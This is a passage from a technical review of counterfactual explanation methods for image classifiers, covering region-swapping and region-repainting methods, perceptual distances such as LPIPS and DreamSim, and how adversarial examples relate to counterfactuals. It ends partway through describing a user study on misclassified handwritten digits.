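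SCOUT is much faster because it runs no trials. On VGG-16, with a map of 14 by 14 cells, it processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the exhaustive search, which needs 38,416 trials for a single replacement. SCOUT's regions also matched the annotated differences between species somewhat better. For species that are easy to confuse, its precision was 0.64, against 0.56 for the exhaustive search. However, SCOUT never changes the query image or checks whether a change would alter the classification, so its account of where two classes differ is plausible but has not been tested as a counterfactual.

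Wang and Vasconcelos repeated the teaching experiment, but darkened everything outside the highlighted regions so that learners couldn't pick up other cues, and added control groups. None of the learners could tell the two warblers apart beforehand. After ten pairs of pictures, learners shown SCOUT's regions scored 95%, those shown whole photographs scored 77%, and those shown random regions scored 60%. The gaps are large, but they come from a single pair of species.

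### Replacing a head with a head

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, went back to swapping cells and addressed the mismatched body parts. They use a second network, trained on images without labels, to judge whether two cells show the same kind of thing. If uᵢ is its description of cell i in the query and u′ⱼ its description of cell j in the distractor, the match between them is

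Lₛ = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

The sum runs over all the distractor's cells, so the matches for one query cell add up to 1. The search then picks the replacement that maximises

log g(target class) + λ log Lₛ

with τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.4. To see how strict this is, suppose a query cell shows a head, and its products with three distractor cells are 0.9 for a head, 0.7 for a neck and 0.2 for a leg. The matches are then about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The leg could still win, but only if it made the target class more than 16 times as probable as the head did.

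Their other change is to search several distractor images of the target class at once, since a single photograph may hide the relevant part or show it from the wrong side. To limit the computation, they discard all but the best-matching 10% of cell pairs before running the classifier. The results below are for birds, with VGG-16 as the classifier.

| Search | Same body part | Replacements | Seconds |
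|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching term | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The matching term alone made the regions more comparable but required more replacements. Class prototypes involve the same tradeoff, since a more meaningful change is also a larger one. On birds, extra distractors more than offset the increase in replacements by giving the search more good matches to choose from. On photographs of dogs, the full method raised the share of matching parts from 3.7% to 16.4% but needed slightly more replacements than the original (6.6 against 6.3). Even on birds, nearly two-thirds of the replacements still did not match.

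The method uses a separate network, rather than the classifier, to measure how well two regions match. When Vandenhende and colleagues used the bird classifier's own features for matching, only 10.1% of the replacements showed the same part, compared with 22.0% for one of the networks trained without labels. They explain that a bird classifier learns to separate different kinds of beak, so it doesn't place all beaks close together. They still consider the explanations faithful, because the classifier alone determines whether the class changes. But the separate network influences which replacements the user sees, so if a classifier responded most strongly to a leg where a head should be, the matching term would tend to hide this.

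Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger teaching study than the earlier ones, with 25 crowd workers and 155 pairs of species. With randomly chosen photographs, workers scored 80.5% after seeing the new explanations, 77.4% after SCOUT's and 76.7% after those of the original method. For a second comparison, they deliberately chose photographs on which their method matched body parts better, and workers scored 82.1% with the new method and 64.3% with the original. This result supports the idea that matching parts help people learn, but the random photographs give a fairer estimate of how much the method helps in general.

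Cell swapping is still used, especially to explain mistakes. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, weaken each cell of a misclassified image in turn to find the one that contributes most to the wrong answer. They replace it with a similar, influential cell from one of 20 correctly classified images, and repeat until the classifier gives the right answer. Choosing the cell to replace before looking for its replacement avoids trying every pair of cells. In their test, the method took 5.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for the method of Goyal and colleagues.

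### Choosing a region and repainting it

Copying regions from one image into another works best when the two images are alike. Two photographs of birds usually have corresponding parts, but two street scenes may not. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps the layout of the query image and uses a generator to change the appearance of what is in it.

A segmentation network first labels every pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on. An encoder then describes the appearance of each category with its own list of numbers, z_c. The generator can rebuild the image from the labels and these lists. To find a counterfactual, STEEX adjusts the lists to minimise

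L_class + 0.3 Σ_c ‖z_c − z_c′‖²

where L_class is the classification loss and z_c′ is the adjusted list for category c. The labels stay fixed, so every object keeps its place and outline. A user can also restrict the change to certain categories, for example by asking what would have to change about the traffic lights alone.

Jacob and colleagues used this to examine a model that decides whether a car may move forward. Turning the traffic light green was enough to change the decision to "move forward", even with a stopped car blocking the way. Green or red gleams on building fronts could also change the decision. In the unrestricted counterfactual, the light turned green and the brake lights of the car ahead went out, so a user who saw only that image could not have told whether both changes were necessary.

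They also trained three classifiers to judge age, each from only the top, middle or bottom of a face, so they partly knew which regions should change. Compared with the other two, the top classifier led to larger changes in hair and hats, the middle one in noses, glasses and eyes, and the bottom one in necks and clothing. The regions that changed therefore reflected what each classifier could use.

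STEEX changed the decision in more than 99.5% of cases for all five classifiers it was tested on. On street scenes its FID was 58.8, compared with 141.6 for an earlier method. Its main restriction is that it keeps the layout fixed, so it cannot add a pedestrian, remove a car or move anything. All the cars in a scene also share one list of numbers, so a user cannot ask about a single car.

### Filling a hole in the photograph

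Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) that every counterfactual image should differ from the original only within a strictly limited region. They show a photograph of a jay that an earlier method changed until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The method had altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. A viewer who expects the head to matter will probably focus on the changes there.

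Their method, RCSB, looks for a realistic image x that satisfies two conditions:

f(x) = target class, and (1 − R) ∘ x = (1 − R) ∘ x₀

Here x₀ is the query image and R is a mask that is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 elsewhere. The second condition keeps every pixel outside the region unchanged.

RCSB fills the region with a Schrödinger bridge, which learns to turn one kind of image into another, whereas a diffusion model starts from pure noise. Here the bridge turns photographs with a noisy hole into complete photographs. The area around the hole is intact from the start, so both the generator and the classifier have real context. Like DiME, RCSB steers each step with the classifier's gradient on a clean estimate of the finished photograph. It can also start with a mixture of noise and the original content in the hole, which preserves more of the original.

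RCSB can find the region automatically. It computes a heatmap of the evidence for the current class, adds up the values within small squares, and keeps the squares with the highest totals, up to 10% to 30% of the image area. A user can instead type the name of an object for a segmentation model to outline, or paint the region by hand.

With automatically chosen regions covering 10% of the image, RCSB did much better than earlier methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For changes between zebras and sorrel horses, its FID was 8.0, compared with 67.7 for ACE with an L2 distance, and its flip rate was 94.7%. For changing smiles in portraits, its FID was 3.04, compared with 21.9 for STEEX.

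As in the earlier comparison on faces, part of this lead comes from leaving most of the photograph unchanged. When Sobieski and colleagues had the method repaint the whole animal, its FID on zebras and horses rose from 8.0 to 32.8, close to the 33.1 of DVCE, which can change any part of the image. They point out that whole animals are harder to repaint and that this test used fewer images, which also raises FID. Even so, the gap between 8.0 and 33.1 does not show that the new content is four times as realistic.

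### Letting the region move

A fixed region may no longer fit once the image starts to change. A smile widens the mouth and raises the cheeks, so a mask drawn around closed lips may be too small. *MaskDiME* solves this by drawing a new mask at every denoising step. It estimates the finished image, measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's score and allows changes only where the effect is greatest. The mask initially covers 5% of the pixels for smiles and 10% for most other tasks, and the method then widens it slightly.

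The method uses two masks, one inside the other. The larger one controls where the noisy image may change, and the smaller one controls which changes go into the clean estimate that the classifier receives. Without the smaller mask, the classifier's influence weakens as the estimate approaches the target class, and the terms that pull the image back towards the original dominate.

In a test on smiles, the guided diffusion process had an FID of 15.94 with no mask, 4.21 with a fixed mask and 0.71 with adaptive masks. RCSB's FID on the same task was 2.98. MaskDiME also needed about a tenth of RCSB's graphics memory. But it did not beat RCSB on ImageNet, where a classifier must distinguish a thousand classes. The classifier's gradients are noisier there, and the masks can end up in the wrong place.

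CLEAR, which works in latent space, runs 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME. At each of its 20 steps, it computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the target class, keeps the highest-scoring pixels, discards all but the largest connected patch and widens that patch slightly. The classifier guides changes to the encoding only inside the patch, while the generator runs as usual elsewhere. Finally, CLEAR restores the original pixels outside the patch. Without this restoration, FID on smiles worsened from 2.18 to 3.52. Keeping the first patch throughout, instead of updating it at each step, worsened FID to 3.40 and reduced the flip rate from 99.6% to 93.7%.

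The FID scores below are for three pairs of animals on ImageNet. The flip rates are for the first pair.

| Method | Region | Zebra and sorrel | Persian and Egyptian cat | Cougar and cheetah | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE with L2 | set by size of change | 67.7 | 107.3 | 74.1 | 81.0% |
| RCSB | fixed, 10% | 8.0 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | adaptive, 10% | 32.5 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 99.7% |
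| CLEAR | adaptive, 30% | 24.3 | 26.7 | 21.6 | 99.9% |

RCSB, the oldest of the three methods with explicit region limits, has the best FID on every pair, although the newer two changed more decisions about zebras and horses. CLEAR came close to RCSB's FID on two of the pairs but changed up to three times as much of the image. None of these scores measures whether a method chose the right region. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CLEAR, noting that the background is unchanged because its pixels are copied, so it does not confirm that the patch is accurate.

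### When the difference is not in one place

All these methods assume that a classification depends on particular parts of the image. This is often reasonable for bird species, since birdwatchers also identify them by beaks, wing bars and patches of colour. The assumption is less clearly reasonable when the classification depends on overall shape, lighting or texture.

Suppose a classifier separates day from night by average brightness alone, with the boundary at 0.5. The query has a brightness of 0.3 everywhere, the distractor has 0.7, and each is divided into 7 by 7 regions. Every replacement raises the average by about 0.008, so the classifier's answer changes after 25 replacements. All 2,401 possible first replacements are equally good, so the search has to pick one arbitrarily. Someone who saw only that pair of regions might conclude that a particular patch of sky was decisive. This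 is a good reason to report the number of replacements along with the picture, since needing 25 suggests that no single region was decisive.

Colour causes a different problem, because a region shows which part of the image the classifier used, but not which property of that part. In the user study *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), a participant who saw a highlighted animal could not tell whether its colour, shape or rotation mattered. *Explaining in Style* (2021) reports that heatmaps and sample patches do not convey size or colour well. Highlighting may also draw attention away from such properties. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour and background less often, than people who did not see them.

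Vandenhende and colleagues partly address this by naming the attribute that contributed most to a replacement. For one pair of birds whose wings differed in both colour and pattern, their method named the pattern. The named attribute was one that distinguishes the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% when the regions came from the original method and 46.7% when they came from SCOUT. Naming attributes this way requires labelled attributes, which most image collections lack.

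Repainting a region can show directly which property affects the classifier's answer. When Sobieski and colleagues limited RCSB to the lemons in a photograph of several fruits, it turned them more orange, and the classifier's answer changed from "lemon" to "orange". The viewer can see that colour was involved, although the texture may have changed as well. The effect of overall shape is harder to show, because STEEX keeps every outline and a mask that covers a tenth of a photograph leaves little room to make an animal taller or slimmer. CLEAR changes only one connected patch, so it cannot produce a counterfactual that needs changes in two separate places, such as the ears and the paws.

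The size of the changed region depends mostly on a preset limit. CLEAR allows changes to 5% of the pixels for smiles, 12% for apparent age and 30% for animals. These limits are sensible, but they can make an explanation look local even if the classifier relied on the whole face.

Sobieski and colleagues also tested RCSB with random masks that covered 10% to 20% of a photograph, regardless of its content. RCSB still changed 87.6% of the decisions between zebras and sorrel horses, and about 97% for each of the other two pairs of animals. These results show that the method is versatile, as Sobieski and colleagues point out. They also raise a further doubt, because if repainting almost any part of a photograph can change the answer, a successful change in one region is weak evidence that the region was the reason for the original answer.

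In the paper's own examples, giving a cat either the paws or the snout of a tiger, with the rest of the photograph unchanged, was enough to make the classifier label it a tiger, so neither change was necessary. On zebras and horses, the automatically chosen regions did somewhat better than the random ones, flipping the label 94.7% of the time while changing only 10% of the image. To find out how small a part of the image a classifier relies on, one would have to compare chosen and random regions of equal size under the same settings, shrinking each until the label no longer changed.

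## Is the distance at fault, or the classifier?

Most of the methods so far avoid adversarial examples by limiting the search, for instance to the outputs of a generator or to a small region of the photograph. If a good enough distance could prevent adversarial examples by itself, those limits would be unnecessary. Researchers disagree about whether it could, partly because they disagree about why the search returns adversarial examples.

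### Three accounts of the noise

Wachter and colleagues first blame the distance. They argue that none of the standard works on adversarial examples used an appropriate one, since they mostly favoured small changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. Their second explanation is that adversarial images don't come from a possible world. They wanted more research on how to characterise natural images before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

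Browne and Swift reject both diagnoses. They agree that a sparse change is easier to take in, but the one-pixel changes mentioned earlier are visible and as sparse as possible, and still explain nothing. Nor do all adversarial images belong to impossible worlds, since some still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. Explanations and adversarial examples solve the same optimisation problem whichever distance it contains, so Browne and Swift look for the difference elsewhere.

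Browne and Swift (2020) suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of the network's hidden neurons instead of pixels, because single pixels have no meaning. In their invented example, a neuron that responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and the classifier would have labelled the image "car" instead of "building" if the activation had been 0.87. This works only if the neurons have clear meanings. Browne and Swift cite one neuron that responded to several kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

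Freiesleben accepts that one search can produce both kinds of image but denies that they are the same thing. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may have the correct label. Imagine a classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer. A search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual, but nobody could fool this classifier, so it would have no adversarial examples. Freiesleben's definitions are:

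counterfactual: d(x′, x) is as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

adversarial: d(x′, x) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and f(x′) is not the true label of x′

An image can meet both definitions, and someone looking for a classifier's mistakes may want one that does.

The definitions also count against Browne and Swift, because meaningful features don't rule out adversarial examples. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant falsely lists two extra pets and gets the loan. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but the applicant has still fooled the bank.

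Misclassification separates the two concepts, but even a perfect classifier can have unreadable counterfactuals. It is right about every image that has a correct label, but a blend of a 3 and a 9 may not have one. The classifier could give such a blend any label without being wrong, and the nearest counterfactual might be such a blend.

### How closely the two kinds of method agree

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They assume that the classifier's score is linear near the query, f(x) = wᵀx + b, and use a squared L2 distance. The change that Wachter and colleagues' method makes then simplifies to

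δ = (s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

where s is the target score and λ is now the weight on the distance. DeepFool, the attack mentioned earlier, makes the change

δ = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

Both move the input along w, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and differ only in how far they move it. If s is zero, they become equal as λ approaches zero. For w = (3, 4) and a score of −5, for example, both then add (0.6, 0.8) to the input, which brings the score to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a different condition, λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), but this doesn't follow from their own formula, under which the two are equal only as λ approaches zero.

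Another well-known attack, by Carlini and Wagner, adds c · w for some constant c. It matches the explanation method, again with λ near zero, when c = (s − f(x)) / ‖w‖². For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the distance between the two results is at most

‖(1/λ)(I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²))(s − f(x)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The same bound holds for DeepFool with c = −f(x) / ‖w‖². They conclude that the results are more alike when the query is already close to the decision boundary.

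They also compare two methods that search a latent space, one designed for explanations (C-CHVAE) and one for "natural" adversarial examples. If both use the same encoder and decoder and may change every feature, their objectives are identical. Their results are then at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two searches moved in latent space and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance.

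The tests used tables of income, bail and credit data. Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then checked whether the rankings agreed. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the rank correlation between an explanation method and an attack was 0.92 to 1.00 when both searched the latent space or neither did, and 0.63 to 0.74 when only one did. Where a method searched therefore affected its ranking more than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

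This gives limited support to Browne and Swift's claim of formal equivalence. Every method in the tests used an L2 distance, so the tests can't show whether another distance would separate explanations from attacks. None of the data were images, and the linear formulas are approximations for neural networks. Pawelczyk and colleagues also count whatever an attack returns as an adversarial example. They did not check whether the new decision on an altered credit record was wrong, which Freiesleben's definition requires for the record to be adversarial.

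### Why a better distance may not be enough

Freiesleben calls it an empirical question whether a better distance would lead to fewer adversarial examples, but gives a reason for doubt. Many published adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so a well-founded distance should also rate them as close. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. If a distance matches human sight, a change that nobody can see has a distance near zero.
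2. For many classifiers, some invisible change to the query image flips the label.
3. Turning the image into a recognisable member of another class takes a visible change, which has a larger distance.
4. The search returns the closest image with a new label, so it returns an invisible change.

Suppose a distance of this kind rates three altered versions of a handwritten 1. The numbers are invented.

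| Candidate | Distance | Flips an ordinary classifier | Flips a classifier that ignores faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1 with faint speckle | 0.01 | yes | no |
| The 1 with a bar added, now a 7 | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| A 7 in someone else's handwriting | 0.8 | yes | yes |

With the ordinary classifier, the search picks the speckled 1. A pixel distance might rank the other two images in the wrong order, and a better distance corrects that, but the speckled 1 still ranks first. The search picks the 7 with the added bar only when the classifier is changed.

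The argument applies only to distances that track what people can see, and an explanation could use another kind. A distance that counts changed pixels, however faint the changes, gives speckle over a whole 28 by 28 image a value of 784 and the bar a value of 8. But it gives a one-pixel change a value of 1, so it excludes adversarial speckle while still allowing adversarial examples that change a single pixel. Counting replaced regions, as in the previous section, also gives speckle a high value.

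Whether an invisible change can flip the label depends on the classifier and has to be tested. Such a flip is not always an error. If a digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, an invisible change could reasonably flip its label.

The conclusion also assumes that the search finds the nearest image, but real searches often stop at a local minimum. The geodesic method of Zaher and colleagues may benefit from this. Its robust network should rate a speckled copy of the query as very close, but the starting point and the generator probably keep the search from reaching one. So the method's good results are compatible with Freiesleben's argument, even though they depend on a better distance.

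A realism constraint blocks the conclusion more directly. If the speckled image lies off the data manifold, the search can't return it, however close it is. This is the second of Wachter and colleagues' two diagnoses, and it holds up better than the first. However, the test of realism has to detect differences that people can't see, because a viewer who can't tell the speckled photograph from the original would have to call both realistic. An autoencoder or generator can distinguish the two because it fails to reproduce the speckle.

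Even this doesn't exclude every adversarial example. Freiesleben thinks that images so close to the original are often realistic but unlike anything in the training data, and that these are the dangerous ones. The "natural" adversarial examples in Pawelczyk and colleagues' comparison were found by searching only a generator's outputs, the kind of restriction that was meant to exclude adversarial examples.

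### Distances fitted to human judgements

Freiesleben's argument concerns an ideal distance. The nearest thing in common use is LPIPS, which many of the studies above use to score closeness. It comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They pass both images through a trained network and compare its responses in several layers:

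d(x, x₀) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ∘ (yₗ − y₀ₗ)‖²

Layer l has a grid of Hₗ by Wₗ positions, and the inner sum runs over all of them. At each position, yₗ and y₀ₗ are the vectors of responses to the two images, each scaled to unit length. The weights wₗ set how much each type of response counts.

To test such distances, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. Each participant saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts and the artefacts of image-processing networks. Each distance's score was the share of human choices it matched. The highest possible score is well below 100% because people disagree. If four out of five people prefer one version, for example, two people picked at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

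| Judge | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity | 63.1% |
| Responses of AlexNet, an image classifier | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

A distance that weights AlexNet's responses equally closed about half the gap between L2 and the human ceiling. Fitting the weights to human judgements slightly improved the scores on most of the tests with real image-processing software. Untrained networks did little better than the older measures, so training matters. But better classifiers don't necessarily give better distances. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which the networks that classified best sometimes matched human judgements less well.

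Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to keep people from judging the objects in the picture. They ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, a question with no single answer. Lewis's "overall similarity" between worlds has the same problem. The tests therefore provide good support for LPIPS as a measure of texture and distortion, but little evidence about whether one face is a small change from another.

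Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, wanted a distance for whole images that also covers pose, layout and the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures of the same kind of thing, and asked people which of two was more like the third. They kept only the 20,019 sets with at least six votes, all of them for the same picture. DreamSim joins the outputs of three large vision networks into one long list of numbers per image and measures the angle between two lists:

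d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(F(x), F(x′))

Here F(x) is the list for image x. Fu and colleagues tuned a small part of each network so that the picture people had chosen usually came out closer. DreamSim then agreed with people on 96.16% of the sets, compared with roughly 90% for the best single network without this tuning. These figures are much higher than those for LPIPS, but Fu and colleagues had removed every set on which people disagreed. DreamSim also gives more weight to foreground objects than to the background, so it would suit explanations of an animal classifier better than those of a classifier that relies on scenery.

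The Wasserstein distance takes a different approach and needs no trained network. It treats brightness as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other:

W(x, x′) = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ over all T

Tᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The amounts leaving a pixel must add up to its brightness in x, and those arriving must add up to its brightness in x′. Both images therefore need the same total brightness, which we scale to 1. If the 20-pixel stroke of the earlier example moves sideways by one pixel, the distance between the images is 1, and if it moves by ten pixels, the distance is 10, whereas L1, L2 and L-infinity are each the same for both moves. Turning the 1 into a 7 gives a distance of 4 if the bar extends sideways from the top of the stroke and c counts horizontal and vertical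 steps. The one-pixel shift is now the smallest change, as it should be, but the ten-pixel shift is still larger than a change of digit.

### What these distances do with adversarial changes

Faint speckle adds little to the Wasserstein distance, because it moves only a little brightness between neighbouring pixels. Freiesleben lists this distance among those that researchers have used to keep adversarial changes hard to notice. According to *R-LPIPS* (2023), Laidlaw and colleagues limit adversarial changes by their LPIPS value instead of a pixel norm. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that this work also led to a defence that worked well against kinds of attack it had not been designed for. A perceptual distance can thus help to train a better classifier, but an ordinary classifier can still have adversarial examples within a limit set by such a distance, as Freiesleben's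 argument predicts.

These distances don't match human sight perfectly either. They rely on neural networks, and *R-LPIPS* notes that they inherit the networks' sensitivity to adversarial changes. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, invisible changes often reversed which of two images was closer to a third according to a metric, although people's judgement stayed the same. *LipSim* (2023) reports that tiny changes can make DreamSim give a large distance between two images that look identical.

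This flaw discourages the search only from using speckle that the distance rates as a large change. The search can still look for other speckle that flips the classifier and barely affects the distance. To rule this out, a distance would have to rate every invisible change that flips the classifier as large, and it would then no longer match human sight.

### Changing the classifier instead

Freiesleben follows Ilyas and colleagues in attributing adversarial examples to patterns that help predict the class in the training data but that people don't use. On this view, the classifier has learned these patterns rather than the concepts people use to tell objects apart. Improving the distance doesn't change that, but training the classifier differently can make it rely less on those patterns.

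Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average error on the training images small. Robust training makes the worst error near each image small:

minimise the average of max ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the error on an image x with true label y, and ε is the largest change the classifier should withstand. If training succeeds, no change smaller than ε flips the label, so any counterfactual is at least ε away from x.

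Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, produced counterfactuals directly in pixel space, with no generator. They searched within a fixed budget of L2 change for an image the classifier would confidently assign to the target class. With an ordinary classifier, confidence immediately rose very high, but only high-frequency noise appeared in the image. With robust classifiers, features of the target class appeared. They conclude that robustness is necessary for visual counterfactuals of this kind. Jeanneret and colleagues likewise report that many papers had found meaningful changes when the classifier was robust and imperceptible noise when it was not.

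This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, because an ordinary L2 norm was enough once the classifier was robust. It counts against Wachter and colleagues' first diagnosis, and against Browne and Swift's claim that the factors people care about are scattered through pixel space and that neither sparse nor dense changes can reveal them. A single pixel still means little to the user of a robust classifier, but the pixels change together in patterns that a viewer can recognise.

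The size of ε alone doesn't explain this result. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 3.9. So a classifier that withstands every change up to 3 could, in principle, flip because of noise that is very hard to see. Experiments have found that such classifiers tend to respond to recognisable features instead, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

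Robust training has a practical drawback too, since a counterfactual from a robust classifier explains that classifier and not the ordinary one that may already be in use. The images are not always realistic either. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier methods as either limited to problems with few classes, or restricted to robust models and often marred by artefacts. Its own method, DVCE, uses a diffusion model but still includes a robust classifier to prevent trivial changes that mean nothing to a viewer, which the diffusion model alone apparently could not do.

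ACE makes a related compromise. Jeanneret and colleagues present its denoising filter as a way to make a brittle classifier robust without modifying its weights, so ACE again keeps the noise out by changing the system that the search has to fool rather than the distance.

### Measuring distance between descriptions

Browne and Swift's demand for meaning suggests comparing descriptions of images instead of pixels or network responses. *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes each image by the objects in it and the relations between them, such as "cat, eating a fish". The distance between two images is the total cost of the edits that turn one description into the other.

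The cost of replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in a hierarchy. If cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals, then replacing "cat" with "mammal" costs 1, with "dog" 2, and with "ant" 4. More specific concepts cost more to add or delete. Users can also set their own costs, for example by giving the replacement of "old" with "young" an infinite cost.

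Computing the minimum edit distance between two large networks of objects and relations takes too long, so Dervakos and colleagues attach each relation to the object it starts from, then match the objects in one image with those in the other so that the total edit distance is as small as possible. The counterfactual is the real image, among those the classifier assigns to the target class, whose description is closest to that of the original image. The method generates no new image, unlike the concept-guided diffusion method described earlier.

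A classifier labelled one photograph "bedroom", and the nearest photograph it labelled "playhouse" differed only by the addition of a child. The second photograph also showed a bedroom, so the classifier may mistake a bedroom with a child in it for a playhouse. Few pixel-level explanations are as easy to read. Dervakos and colleagues also identified the most common edits between two classes. Changing bedrooms into vets' offices mostly meant adding animals, and a second collection of photographs gave very similar results.

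Dervakos and colleagues showed 33 people bird photographs retrieved by their description-based method and by the region-swapping method of Vandenhende and colleagues. Participants chose the bird that was more like the one in the query photograph, ignoring pose and background. For one classifier, 35% of the answers favoured the description-based method, 15% favoured the other and 50% were "can't tell". For a second classifier, the figures were 24%, 14% and 63%. Dervakos and colleagues conclude that users find the explanations understandable and satisfactory, but the participants only judged similarity. The result does suggest that a distance between descriptions can match people's sense of which birds are alike at least as well as a method with access to the classifier's internals.

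The edited image never reaches the classifier. Dervakos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the first bedroom, with a child added, would have become a "playhouse". The two photographs may also differ in ways that the descriptions leave out, such as lighting or wallpaper, and the classifier may have responded to one of these differences. Users could investigate by collecting more photographs of children in bedrooms.

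Freiesleben's argument applies here in an extreme form. Adding speckle to a photograph doesn't change its description, so the speckled photograph is at distance zero from the original. The method avoids adversarial examples only because it chooses among real photographs that somebody has described. Dervakos and colleagues were already experimenting with generative models that would carry out the edits and produce an image for the classifier to label. That would test the counterfactual, but many different images would fit the edited description equally well, and some might change the classifier's label for reasons unrelated to the child.

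## Should a counterfactual be the nearest image or a typical one?

Suppose a classifier labels a handwritten digit a five, and someone asks what would have made it a three. A search for the nearest image with the new label may return one that the classifier scores at 51% for "three". A search for a typical three continues past that point and changes more of the digit. Both images may be realistic, so keeping the search on the data manifold doesn't settle which explains more.

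### The case for the nearest image

Freiesleben treats closeness as part of the definition of a counterfactual. An attacker doesn't need the closest possible image, and may prefer one well past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other classifiers too. But an explanation that changes more than it has to can mislead. In Freiesleben's example, two altered versions of a refused loan application would both succeed. One is the closest possible, and the other is the same except that it also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. The classifier's decision doesn't depend on gender here, but an applicant who saw only the second version would think gender was a cause of the refusal. The changes in that version are sufficient for a different decision, but not all of them are necessary.

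The nearest counterfactual contains no change that the classifier didn't need, because undoing such a change would give an even closer input with the same new label. This holds for L1, L2 and any other distance that shrinks whenever part of a change is undone. A typical example of the new class can include unneeded changes. If most of a bank's successful applicants are men with high incomes, a typical successful application will differ from a refused woman's in gender as well as income, whether or not the classifier uses gender.

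Each part of the nearest change is necessary only given the other parts, though. A quite different change might also work, as with the cat that became a "tiger" when either its paws or its snout was changed. A necessary change can also be unreadable, like the speckle in the nearest adversarial image. The argument therefore favours the nearest image only among those that a person can make sense of.

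It is also a weaker requirement than being the nearest image. One could start from a typical three and undo visible changes one at a time, as long as the classifier still labelled the image a three. In the result, no remaining visible change could be undone on its own without losing that label, but some other three might still be closer.

Freiesleben considers closeness less important than misclassification for distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples, and accepts that more distant inputs can be relevant explanations. But anyone who accepts a counterfactual that is only close enough is either ignoring a better explanation or admitting that the distance measure doesn't quite fit the context.

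### The case for a typical image

An image just over the decision boundary barely belongs to its new class and may not be a good example of its old one either. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) object to searches for the smallest change for this reason. Cao and colleagues' galaxy experiment supports the objection, since training on ordinary counterfactuals made a classifier worse. Van Looveren and Klaise accepted less sparse changes for the same reason when they added prototypes to the search.

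Most such arguments rest on intuition. Delaney and colleagues say that researchers had proposed more than 100 counterfactual methods by 2022 but tested only about 7% of them on users. They therefore asked people to make counterfactuals themselves and compared these with counterfactuals from four methods.

### What people draw

Their classifier labelled 98.93% of the MNIST test images correctly. They took 50 of the 107 images it got wrong and showed them to 42 computer science students, along with the classifier's label and the correct one. The students edited each image with an on-screen pen and eraser. The researchers asked half of them to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half to make "the smallest possible changes needed". In a pilot, five more students edited 30 misclassified sketches of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas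 from QuickDraw, a collection of drawings that people made in 20 seconds each.

The four methods were Wachter and colleagues' search with an L1 distance, CEM, the prototype method and REVISE. Each method produced one counterfactual per image, so Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' versions of each image before comparing them with the methods' counterfactuals.

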